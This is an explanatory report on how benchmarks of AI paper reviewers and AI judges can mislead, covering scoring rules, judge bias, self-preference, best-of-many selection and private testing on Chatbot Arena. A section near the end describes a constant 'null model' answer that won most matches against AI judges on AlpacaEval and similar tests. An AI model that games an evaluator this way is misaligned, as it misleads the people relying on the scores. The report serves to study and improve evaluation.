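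AI reviewers' own emphasis does not reliably show which concerns are decisive, meaning serious enough to block acceptance. Jin tested four public AI reviewers on 48 papers about AI safety, half of them accepted by machine learning conferences and half rejected. Jin compared the AI reviewers' concerns with the 670 that human reviewers had raised and recorded which ones were decisive. On accepted papers, most of the systems that did not use multiple agents presented 25% to 55% of their concerns as decisive. The area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, had treated none of the human reviewers' concerns about those papers as decisive.

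Finding problems and judging how much they matter turned out to be separate skills. Jin ran three of the systems on the same language model, Claude Opus. One of them tied for the highest recall on rejected papers, matching 44% of the human reviewers' concerns, but it also presented 49% of its concerns on accepted papers as decisive, the highest share of any system. A benchmark that counted only matched concerns would not detect this fault.

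These rates are approximate. Few of the systems label severity clearly, so Jin had to infer it from the wording and structure of most reviews. An area chair may also have accepted a paper despite a flaw that an AI reviewer was right to call decisive.

A long list of concerns can hide poor judgement about severity, a problem Jin calls concern dilution. If a review wrongly presents three concerns as decisive, they make up 30% of a list of ten but only 10% of a list of 30. The author still sees three false alarms at the top of either list. Jin therefore also computes a score from only the few most severe concerns in each review, which an author is likely to act on first.

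### Three AI reviewers under two rules

Published results for three AI reviewers show that the choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The results come from PeerReview Bench, a set of 78 papers from Nature and its sister journals. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from an expert study of human and AI reviews. Precision on this benchmark is the share of a reviewer's concerns that an AI judge finds correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' concerns that the AI reviewer also raises, counting only human concerns that two experts agreed met the same three conditions.

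The last column is concerns per paper multiplied by precision. It only approximates the number of concerns per paper that pass all three conditions, because a reviewer's precision may be higher or lower on papers where it raises more concerns.

| AI reviewer | Concerns per paper | Precision | Recall | Concerns that pass, per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 10.7 |
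| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 45.4% | 6.6 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4, up to 15 concerns | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 7.0 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7, up to 5 concerns | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 3.4 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4, up to 5 concerns | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 3.4 |

OpenAIReview has the lowest precision and the most passing concerns. CMU Paper Reviewer with a limit of 15 has the highest precision, but its count of passing concerns is well below OpenAIReview's and only just above the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's. With a limit of five, CMU Paper Reviewer has the fewest passing concerns with either language model, so ranking the three products by count exactly reverses their ranking by precision.

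The project's web page, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, lists the precision of 95.5% next to an average of 4.7 concerns, but in the paper's table those figures come from different configurations. The precision is from GPT-5.4 with a limit of 15, and the average is from Claude Opus 4.7 with a limit of five.

OpenAIReview's longer lists had about four more passing concerns per paper than those of CMU Paper Reviewer with a limit of 15, but they recovered slightly less of what human reviewers had raised (41.0% recall versus 42.3%). Each additional concern counts fully, whether it is a real problem that the human reviewers missed or a minor point that the AI judge overrated.

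The precision figures are also biased. Kim and colleagues built both the benchmark and CMU Paper Reviewer, whose reviews support each concern with quotations and comments, a format that suits a test requiring enough evidence. For the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, they counted each bullet point under "Weaknesses" as a concern, and a short bullet can be correct but fail for lack of evidence. Its precision was 59.8%, but some of the criticisms that failed may have been correct. If a judge asked only whether each concern was genuine, as in a residual-concern count, precision would rise for any system that raised correct but minor or thinly supported concerns.

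### The effect of a limit on length

When the score is a count of concerns, a reviewer limited to five cannot score more than five, however well it chooses them. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit on CMU Paper Reviewer with GPT-5.4 from five to 15, its average rose from 3.6 concerns to 7.4. Its precision also rose slightly, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, so the lower limit had kept out useful criticisms. But a match between the two versions would still measure a setting that the user can change.

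The language model has a similar effect. Two of the systems in Jin's study raised an average of 10.6 and 11.5 concerns per paper on Claude Opus, but 5.2 and 4.8 on GPT-4o, an older model. A benchmark that ran one product on Opus and its rival on GPT-4o could produce a large difference in counts even if the two scaffolds were equally good.

Organisers can remove the advantage of a longer list by giving every review the same length. Havranek and Irsova (2026) did this in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, using 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that combine the results of earlier ones). Each paper's authors ranked three AI reports by how useful they were for improving the paper, without knowing which system had written which. One report came from a single pass by a leading language model, and the other two came from tools in which several AI agents debate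 the paper. Havranek and Irsova had built these tools and expected them to win, but the papers' authors found the single-pass report more useful.

Refine's benchmark had the opposite result, with Refine winning 94.8% of its matches against single-shot reviewers. The two tests differ in their systems, papers and judges, so length may not explain the disagreement. An organiser could measure the effect of length directly by scoring the same pairs of reviews twice, first in full and then using only the ten concerns each system ranks as most important.

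## How far an AI judge can be trusted to rank reviews

Some benchmarks, such as *ScholarPeer*, ask an AI judge which of two reviews is better. Others ask it whether a single concern is valid, and a residual-concern count depends on that judgment. A judge can be good at one task and bad at the other, so even if it picks the same reviews as experts, it may not be able to tell a true criticism from a false one.

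### Why judging a concern takes a reviewer's skill

Suppose an AI reviewer says that the proof of a paper's main theorem divides by a quantity that can be zero. To check this, the judge must follow the proof and work out whether the quantity can be zero, which takes much of the skill needed to find the problem. Checking is somewhat easier than finding because the judge already knows where to look. Some concerns take only arithmetic to check, such as a claim that a column of figures does not add up to its total. But deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion takes the expertise that the benchmark is meant to test.

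An AI judge and a reviewer that run on the same language model can make the same mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly treats a common statistical method as invalid for small samples. The reviewer criticises ten papers for using the method, and the judge accepts all ten criticisms. If a rival on a different model finds a real error that the judge's model does not understand, the judge may reject it. The first reviewer could then rank above the rival, even though its ten criticisms were wrong.

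A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each accept 10% of false concerns and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1% of them, but if they make the same mistakes, both will accept 10%. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that counts a result only when two different AI judges agree. This removes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both share.

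Choosing between two whole reviews should require the same checks, since a review full of false criticisms is bad. But a judge can also choose by tone, format and apparent thoroughness, and readers can't tell from its verdict alone whether it checked anything.

### The judge that ranked human writing eighth out of ten

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on a related task: judging literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic, rather than referee reports on a single paper. The experts were 105 people with experience of writing AI papers. They were given pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew, in random order, and made about 3,000 judgements. Each judgement covered four specific criteria and the draft's overall usefulness as a starting point for research.

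The experts ranked human drafts first on every criterion. For overall utility, the human drafts had an Elo rating of 1,669, and the best of the nine AI systems, GPT-5.2, had 1,449. AI systems won 208 (23%) of the 904 decided matches against human drafts.

The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, the language model Qwen3-235B, with a short prompt. Its verdicts gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. Those ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would lose to a human draft about once in 280,000 matches. Five hundred comparisons are too few to establish such odds, but the reversal is clear, since the judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten.

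Zhao and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely each judge's ranking of the ten matched the experts' ranking. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also tested two stronger judges. The last column gives how often the experts agreed with each other.

| Criterion | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
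| Literature coverage | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 83% |
| Claim support | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 56% |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 56% |
| Overall utility | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 86% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude did much better than Qwen on most criteria, so the rating of 310 describes one judge, not AI judges in general. Both were weakest on claim support, meaning whether the cited papers back up what the draft says. Of the five criteria, this one is the closest to a test of whether a concern is valid. The experts agreed with each other on it only 56% of the time, so their own disagreement may explain some of their mismatch with the AI judges.

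Nearly all of Qwen's error on overall utility concerned the human drafts. In the published ratings, its ranking of the nine AI systems alone has a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' ranking, so an AI-only benchmark would have made it look like an excellent judge. Adding the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64. Zhao and colleagues report 0.47, perhaps because they used only the 500 sampled comparisons.

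A judge can make such an error and still correlate highly with the experts. If it kept all nine AI systems in the experts' order but moved the human drafts from first place to sixth, the correlation would be 0.82, slightly above Claude's result for overall utility.

Agreement between AI judges is not good evidence that they are right. On overall utility, Qwen agreed with the experts 61% of the time and with another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, 75% of the time. If both judges matched the experts 61% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree with each other on only about 52% of matches. The extra agreement suggests that the judges share preferences that the experts do not have.

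Zhao and colleagues showed the judge expert verdicts on past comparisons with a similar structure or topic, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation on overall utility rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for Qwen and from 0.81 to 0.98 for Claude. With randomly chosen examples, Qwen's correlation rose only to 0.63. However, because the suggestions came from human drafts, the judge may partly have learned to recognise human writing.

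The ratings of literature reviews don't carry over to referee reports, because a good literature review organises a whole field, while a good referee report makes correct criticisms of one paper, which the judge can check against the text. But an AI judge might still favour AI reviews in any benchmark that compares them with human ones. There are hints of this in *ReviewerToo*, where the AI judge gave average human reviewers a low rating, and in King and Worthington's comparison, where an AI judge favoured the AI reviews more often than former editors did.

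### Two validations with better results

The evidence from *ScholarPeer* is more favourable to AI judges. Before the main experiment, its researchers compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human experts on 100 papers. They report a correlation of 0.53, agreement of 88% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

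Agreement of 88% and a kappa of 0.76 imply a chance agreement of about 50%. With two possible verdicts, this happens when the judge or the experts choose each verdict about half the time. The 88% would be less impressive if both usually favored the same system. For example, if the judge and the experts each chose ScholarPeer's review 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of matches by chance.

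The correlation of 0.53 is less reassuring. If it was calculated from scores, the judge's scores account for only about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in the experts' scores.

This judge had the paper and could search the web, which may partly explain why it agreed with experts more often than Qwen did. Experts also compared ScholarPeer's reviews blind with those of five rivals, on 20 papers per rival, and consistently preferred ScholarPeer's. That directly supports the benchmark's conclusion, although 20 papers are too few to measure each margin well.

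All the papers were submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, so the validation does not cover clinical trials or proofs in economics. The 88% is also an average, so the judge's mistakes could have favoured one system.

Repeated judging can show that an AI judge is consistent, but the judge still needs to be validated. Over three runs, ScholarPeer's overall win rates had standard deviations of about one percentage point or less, but a judge with a constant bias would be just as stable. These standard deviations also leave out the chance error from the choice of papers, which is about seven percentage points in the 50-paper comparison with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

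As precautions in *ReviewerToo*, Sahu and colleagues removed the systems' names, standardised the reviews' format and randomised which review came first. They then inspected 5% of the judge's verdicts and reported discrepancies in fewer than 3%.

Experts disagreed with each other more often than that in LitReview Arena, on 14% of matches for overall utility and 44% for research suggestions. The difference may arise because Sahu and colleagues inspected the verdicts to confirm that the judge had followed its instructions. A verdict can pass that check more easily than it can match an expert's independent choice between two unlabelled reviews. The instructions covered depth, actionability, balance, clarity and helpfulness, but had no separate criterion for whether the criticisms were true.

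The average human reviewer's recommendation matched the conference's decision to accept or reject a paper 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the best AI system. Yet the AI judge rated that system's reviews more than 1,100 Elo points higher than the human reviews. Sahu and colleagues infer that people judge papers well but write less helpful reviews. However, a judge biased against human writing could produce the same pattern. The comparison of recommendations favors the human reviewers, because the conference used their reviews to make its decisions.

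### Order and length

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues against using AI judges because they have high variance and position bias, a tendency to favour a review because of where it appears in the prompt. The paper instead scores AI reviews partly by their similarity to human ones. But human reviews miss things, and the paper's two similarity measures produced different winners. Its own system, InternReviewer, beat GPT-5.2 on the measure it had been trained on and lost on the other.

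Randomising the order of the two reviews stops position bias from consistently helping one system, but the bias still causes wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge picks whichever review comes first in 30% of matches and is right in the rest. It will be wrong in 15% of matches, and a system that should win 90% of its matches will win only 78%. An organiser who has the judge compare each pair in both orders can count how often the verdict changes and treat those matches as draws.

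Longer reviews may also have an advantage, as they did with the human evaluators in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment. *ScholarPeer* checked for this by comparing lengths. Its system's reviews averaged 597 words, human reviews 788, and those of DeepReviewer-14B, a rival AI reviewer, 2,156. The ScholarPeer system still won 90.5% of its matches against DeepReviewer-14B, so the paper concluded that length bias was not a concern.

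The check shows that length did not decide those matches, but the judge could still favor longer reviews. Even if it gave extra credit for every additional 100 words, it could still rank a much better short review higher. The extra credit would matter more when two reviews are similar in quality. A better test would change only the length, as Goldberg and colleagues did.

### Style and AI-written text

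The clearest measurements of a preference for AI writing come from studies of papers rather than reviews. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had a program built on DeepSeek language models write papers from the same keywords. The program ran no experiments and instead reported the results it predicted.

An AI reviewer, also built on a DeepSeek model, then scored all the papers. When Li and colleagues compared papers with the same keywords, the AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human-written one in 26%, with the rest tied. The AI reviewer would have accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

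Human annotators disagreed with the AI reviewer. Li and colleagues showed them the 15 pairs with the largest gap between the AI reviewer's scores. The annotators preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. Because the sample was small and included only extreme cases, it shows that the AI reviewer and people can disagree sharply, but not how often they do.

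The AI reviewer had already passed a validation on 100 other ICLR submissions. Its scores had a 0.50 correlation with human scores, close to the 0.53 in ScholarPeer's validation, and it correctly predicted 73.7% of the conference's decisions. But people wrote all those papers, so the validation could not show whether the reviewer preferred AI-written ones. A judge needs to be validated on the kind of comparison the benchmark makes.

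Wording alone accounts for some of the preference. Li and colleagues had a language model rephrase human-written papers while keeping their content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25 gain is almost as large as the 0.28 gap between the AI-written and human-written papers in the main experiment. Some of the gain may be deserved, since rephrasing can make a paper clearer.

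The AI-written papers were also shorter, so a preference for AI writing isn't necessarily a preference for longer text. Their vocabulary was more varied, but this is hard to interpret because shorter texts repeat fewer words.

The human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more negative words, such as words about risks and limitations. If AI judges react to reviews in the same way, which Li and colleagues did not test, they might favour the gentler of two equally accurate reviews.

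An AI judge's general preference for AI writing gives neither side an advantage when AI systems wrote both reviews. But a preference for particular wording can still favour the system whose style is closer to it. Standardising the format, as Sahu and colleagues did, removes differences in headings and bullet points but not in wording.

### Preference for related models

A judge may favour text from its own language model or a related one, an effect called self-preference. In a similar effect, preference leakage, the judge favours a system that has learned from text the judge's model wrote. Both matter for AI reviewers because so many run on the same few models. In *LLM-REVal*, however, AI-written papers still did better when Li and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek reviewer with GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5, so self-preference does not fully explain that result.

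The ratings in LitReview Arena contain a small sign of self-preference. Qwen3-235B was both the judge and one of the nine AI systems, and another, Qwen Deep Research, came from the same developer. On overall utility, the judge ranked the AI systems in the same order as the experts, except that each Qwen system swapped places with the rival just above it. The experts had rated the two systems in each swap within 40 Elo points of each other, so chance could easily explain the changes.

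The results in *ScholarPeer* are mixed on whether an AI judge favours its own model's writing. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ScholarPeer ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against AgentReview, another scaffolded reviewer, ScholarPeer won 80% of matches when AgentReview also ran on Gemini, but only 57% when it ran on Claude. Either Claude made AgentReview better or the judge favoured its own model's writing. Against single-shot reviewers, ScholarPeer's win rate was almost the same for both models, at 73% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 74% against Claude.

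The researchers also ran the reviewers on Claude and used Gemini as the judge. ScholarPeer won 79% of matches against AgentReview, so its lead did not depend on having Claude as the judge. This test does not isolate self-preference, because ScholarPeer's language model changed along with the judge. To do that, an organiser would have to give both judges the same reviews and compare the results.

When different models judged the same matches, two Gemini models agreed with each other 88% of the time, while Claude agreed with each of them 77% to 79% of the time. A second judge from another developer is therefore probably a more independent check than one from the same family.

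### How judge errors change a win rate

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, never draw, and A's review is truly better on a share q of the papers. Let Se be the chance that the judge picks A when A is better, and Sp the chance that it picks B when B is better. (The abbreviations come from sensitivity and specificity, the terms for the accuracy of medical tests.) A wins a match either because it deserves to and the judge sees this, or because B deserves to and the judge is wrong, so

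observed win rate = q × Se + (1 − q) × (1 − Sp).

If reviewers A and B are equally good, each should win half of their matches. But if the judge picks A in 95% of the matches A should win, and picks B in only 60% of the matches B should win, then A wins 47.5% of all matches correctly and another 20% by mistake. Its observed win rate is 67.5%, although it is no better than B.

| A's true win rate | Se 80%, Sp 80% | Se 95%, Sp 60% | Se 100%, Sp 20% |
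|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 56.5% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 67.5% | 90% |
| 70% | 62% | 78.5% | 94% |
| 90% | 74% | 89.5% | 98% |

If the judge's errors affect both reviewers equally, they pull the win rate towards 50% but leave the better reviewer ahead. Errors that favour reviewer A can reverse the result. For example, if the judge picks A in 95% of the matches A deserves to win (Se) but picks B in only 60% of the matches B deserves to win (Sp), A appears to win most matches even when it deserves only 30% of them.

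If Refine and its opponents were evenly matched, the judge would have needed a very strong bias to give Refine its overall win rate of about 90%. For example, it could have picked Refine in every match Refine should have won and in 80% of those it should have lost. Qwen was at least that biased against human drafts, but Refine's opponents were all AI systems. A smaller bias could still have exaggerated a real lead. If the judge picked Refine in every match it should have won and in half of those it should have lost, a true win rate of 80% would become 90%.

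A judge's overall agreement with experts limits how far its win rate can differ from theirs. If they disagree on 12% of matches, the two win rates can differ by at most 12 percentage points, and the gap is that large only if every disagreement favours the same system. In ScholarPeer's validation, the judge agreed with experts 88% of the time. If that rate holds for every opponent, ScholarPeer's 90.5% win rate against DeepReviewer-14B would have been at least 78.5% with expert judges. Its 54% win rate against the Stanford Agentic Reviewer could have been anywhere from 42% to 66%, so experts might have preferred the other system.

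An organiser who knows both error rates can correct the win rate by solving the formula for q:

q = (observed win rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example of two equal reviewers, this gives (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.50, the true value.

The correction also magnifies random error. In 200 independent matches, an observed win rate of 67.5% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.55 raises this to 6.0 points for the corrected rate. If Se and Sp add up to 1, the judge is equally likely to pick A whether A or B is better, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

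The error rates are also uncertain, because the organiser must estimate them from matches that people have judged. Suppose B was better in 20 of those matches, and the judge picked B in 12 of the 20. The estimate of Sp is 60%, but its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Across that interval, even if Se is exactly 95%, the corrected win rate could be from just under 20% to just over 60%.

Error rates measured on one pair of reviewers may not apply to another. A judge that recognises a much better review may do little better than guess between two good ones. A wrong corrected win rate usually looks plausible, but sometimes it is impossible. For example, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, an observed win rate of 98% gives a corrected rate of 105%, so either chance raised the observed rate or the error rates are wrong for those matches.

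The formula also assumes that one review in each pair is truly better and that the organiser can find out which. If experts disagree about the winner, Se and Sp depend on whose verdicts the organiser uses, and the corrected win rate estimates only how often those experts would have preferred A.

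## How a comparison can be tuned to favour one system

The organiser of a head-to-head benchmark chooses the papers, the opponents, the judge, the scoring rule and which results to publish. Each choice can change the win rate even if the two systems stay the same. When the organiser also makes one of the systems, these choices can favour it through deliberate selection, through ordinary development, or because the organiser built the system to do what the test measures.

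Deliberate selection means trying several versions of the test and publishing the one where the organiser's product wins by the largest margin. This is the only one of the three routes that implies bad faith.

Ordinary development can have the same effect. A team runs each new version of its reviewer on a set of papers, has an AI judge score the results and keeps the changes that raise the scores. If the team later publishes a comparison using the same papers and judge, only its own reviewer will have been repeatedly adjusted to that test. Tan compared early versions of OpenAIReview with Refine's comments on four of Refine's own example papers, using an AI judge to decide whether two comments raised the same issue. OpenAIReview's later benchmark drew its papers from other sources, which reduces the risk. GitHub uses its benchmark to evaluate changes to its own code reviewer, according to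 Help Net Security, but treats tests with users as the final measure.

A test can also favour a product even if nobody tuned the product to the test. A team that believes a good review should be exhaustive will build an exhaustive reviewer and, in good faith, measure quality by counting the concerns in each review.

### The choices, from papers to publication

An organiser can favour one system first through the choice of papers. According to Velikov, Refine was designed for long economics papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAIReview, which comes from the same research group, with other reviewers. One of its tests used only the first ten pages of machine learning papers. Refine was not in that test, but it would have had little chance there to show what it does best.

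The types of error in the test papers can also affect the ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers, coarse found 40% of the reasoning errors and Reviewer3 found 10%. Reviewer3 found 35% of the errors in experiments and coarse found 26%, though the confidence intervals overlapped. A benchmark of theoretical papers could therefore rank coarse higher, and one of experimental papers could rank Reviewer3 higher. Readers can check whether the organiser sampled the papers at random from a stated source and reported the results by field.

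The choice of opponents can also favour one system, as can their versions, prompts and computing budgets. OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the planted errors when it ran on GPT-5.5, while coarse's best result was 20.7%, on the cheaper model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nguyen and colleagues did not run coarse on GPT-5.5. On DeepSeek, OpenAIReview found 55.8%, so about 16 points of the 51-point gap came from the language model, and 35 points remained when both systems used DeepSeek.

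A rival system can also behave differently in a test from its published description. According to Velikov, a review from coarse contains 20 or more detailed comments, but in the test on machine learning papers coarse's best configuration averaged 6.4. The model may explain the difference, because that configuration ran on Grok-4.1-Fast, a cheap model on which OpenAIReview averaged only about 4.5 comments. A reader can check whether the benchmark reports each system's exact version, model, prompt and cost per paper, and whether the rivals' makers had a chance to correct the settings. The prompt matters most for single-shot reviewers, because the organiser usually writes it.

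The organiser then decides how many concerns each review may contain, how finely to split them, and what unit to use for scoring. Tenki (2026), which sells an AI code reviewer, tested seven tools on 50 code changes containing 122 bugs and ranked the tools by the share of bugs they found. Other companies use the share of code changes in which a tool found at least one bug. If one tool found exactly one bug in every change, and another found all 73 bugs in 30 of the changes, the second would rank higher by bugs found (73 against 50) and the first would rank higher by changes (50 against 30).

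| Unit of scoring | One bug in every change | All the bugs in 30 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one bug found | 100% | 60% |
| Bugs found | 41% | 60% |

Both units are reasonable, but they produce different winners. Readers can recalculate the ranking under another unit only if the organiser publishes the individual verdicts.

The choice of judge and the judge's instructions can also affect which system wins. In King and Worthington's study, the AI reviews did better under an AI judge than under former journal editors who used the same criteria. The editors saw only ten pairs, according to Times Higher Education, so some of the difference may be chance. Instructions can favour one format. Tenki counts a bug as found only if a comment on the relevant line identifies the faulty code and explains its impact, so a tool that describes the bug only in its summary gets no credit.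 A reader can check the judge's full prompt and look for results from a second judge.

The organiser also needs rules for ties and for failed runs. Suppose A and B are compared on 100 papers, B crashes on ten of them, and A wins 54 of the other 90. A's win rate is 64% if a crash counts as a loss and 60% if the organiser drops those papers. If the organiser reruns B until it works, the win rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. Counting a crash as a loss is reasonable because a customer would have received no review, but dropping the paper or rerunning B is also reasonable because the organiser's own installation may have caused the crash. A reader can compare the number of matches planned with the number counted, and check that the same rule applied to both systems.

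An organiser can also raise a system's win rate by stopping the comparison when that system is ahead. Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, play up to 100 matches, and the organiser stops as soon as A is ten wins ahead. A reaches that lead 32% of the time. If the organiser always played all 100 matches, A would finish at least ten wins ahead only 18% of the time. Fixing the number of papers in advance guards against this, and a reader can look for a dated plan that states the number.

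Finally, the organiser decides which results to publish. GitHub keeps the scores in its ranking of code reviewers private until the organisers approve a submission. After a tool's first entry, GitHub publishes a new score only if it is higher than the old one. Repeatedly submitting an unchanged tool could therefore raise its published score but never lower it. GitHub runs each tool three times, which makes the scores less noisy and limits this gain.

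### Publishing the best of ten tests

Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, are compared on 20 papers, and each has a 50% chance of winning on any paper. A's win rate will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points. If the organiser runs ten independent tests of this size and publishes only A's best result, the published win rate will average about 67%, because the highest of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (50 + 1.54 × 11.2 ≈ 67).

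| Independent tests run | Expected best win rate, 20 papers | 100 papers | 500 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 5 | 63% | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| 50 | 75% | 61% | 55% |

IsItCredible claimed 15 wins in 20 pairings. If two systems were equally good, a given one would win at least 15 of 20 pairings in only 2% of single tests, but the best of ten independent tests would reach that figure 19% of the time. There is no evidence that IsItCredible's makers selected their result, but a reader who does not know how many tests they ran cannot tell which percentage applies. The usual confidence interval does not solve this, because it assumes a single test.

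Ten versions of a test are rarely independent, because they often share papers and reviews and differ only in something like the judge's prompt. If A happens to do well on the 20 papers, it will do well under most prompts, so choosing the best prompt adds only the luck that differs between prompts. If every pair of versions has a correlation of r, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). For ten versions with a correlation of 0.8, the expected best win rate is about 58%, compared with 67% for independent versions. An organiser who wanted to exploit luck would gain more by changing the papers than by rewording the prompt.

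These figures account only for luck. If some versions of the test really favour A, the selected result also reflects that advantage, and adding papers will not remove it. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 90% win rate, because if the systems were equal, the best of ten independent tests on 20 papers would reach 18 wins only 0.2% of the time.

Selection can affect a comparison even when the organiser reports everything. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each system raised more comments on the weaker of two papers. OpenAIReview scored 83% with the best of six language models and between 60% and 80% with the other five, and the paper lists all six results. Reviewer3, which does not let users choose a model, scored 80%. OpenAIReview's three-point lead therefore depends on taking the best of its six results.

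### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that read images.

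To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, and says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also rejects a simulated gain of 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about the simulated gain, giving about 100 points from ten versions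 in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

LMArena's estimate is plausible if only luck is counted. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high on average. But Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that voters like more or less than others, and new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing a version that voters prefer. LMArena considers this advantage legitimate because the testing helps a company find its best model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product.

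Voters' preference for Llama 4 could mislead buyers because the tested version was not the one released to the public. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking separately.

The rules are now stricter, but companies may still test several versions privately. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing remains preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release. A company that gives Arena early access to a model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Nobody can stop Arena's test of a public model once it has started, but a company can still withdraw an unreleased one.

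Singh and colleagues also trained a language model on different mixtures of data while keeping the training budget fixed. When the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on Chatbot Arena itself. Those two features make the experiment more relevant to AI reviewers, whose benchmarks also usually have a fixed set of papers and an AI judge.

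### The constant answer that won in 2024

A system can score highly with an AI judge without giving good answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test with an AI judge, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval figure was already corrected for answer length, one of several measures that organisers had introduced to make such tests harder to game.

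The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Recent benchmarks of AI reviewers use much newer judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6, and the text that worked in 2024 may not work on them. The result is still a reason to include a control, and an organiser could do this by entering the same generic review for every paper, with requests for a larger sample and a longer discussion of limitations. If that review wins more than a few matches, the judge is not checking the criticisms against the papers.

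### Why makers usually rank their own products first

Refine, coarse and IsItCredible each came out ahead in their makers' own comparisons. CMU Paper Reviewer had the highest precision and OpenAIReview found the most planted errors, each in a test by its own makers. The same happened in code review, where Tenki's tool found 1.9 times as many bugs as the next best in a benchmark that Tenki calls independent.

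Coarse's makers say it beats Refine, and Refine's makers report that Refine wins nearly all its matches against single-shot reviewers. But Nguyen and colleagues found that a single prompt caught more planted errors than coarse on all four language models they tried with both. Each claim could be true for its own papers and measure, but all three can't be true under one common measure of quality.

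One explanation is that makers build their systems for the qualities they later measure. OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage and averages 19 comments per paper when it runs on GPT-5.5. Its makers' test gives a system credit for each planted error it finds and subtracts nothing for false criticisms. Coarse and Reviewer3 concentrate on a few priorities, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that counting the errors found may undervalue these systems. In the test by CMU Paper Reviewer's makers, OpenAIReview had the lowest precision of the three products. False criticism was the most common reason users of OpenAIReview's website voted against its comments, accounting for 38.5% of the 283 negative votes. A language model assigned those reasons, so the percentage is approximate.

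Selective publication adds to the pattern of makers' tests favouring their own products. If ten makers each run one honest test and only those whose product comes first announce their results, every published test will put its maker's product first, even though no maker chose among its own results.

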